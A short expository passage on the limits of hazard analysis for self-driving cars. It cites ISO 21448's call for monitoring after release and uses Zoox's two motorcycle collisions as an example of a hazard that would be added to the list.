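With this method, analysts can list only the hazards they imagine. The entries here are easy to write because the crashes have already happened, but an engineer in 2021 might have written "the car hits something else while pulling over" without thinking of a person under the car. ISO 21448 therefore also calls for monitoring after release, so that engineers can add new hazards to the list. They would have added at least one after Zoox's two motorcycle collisions, which happened four days apart.
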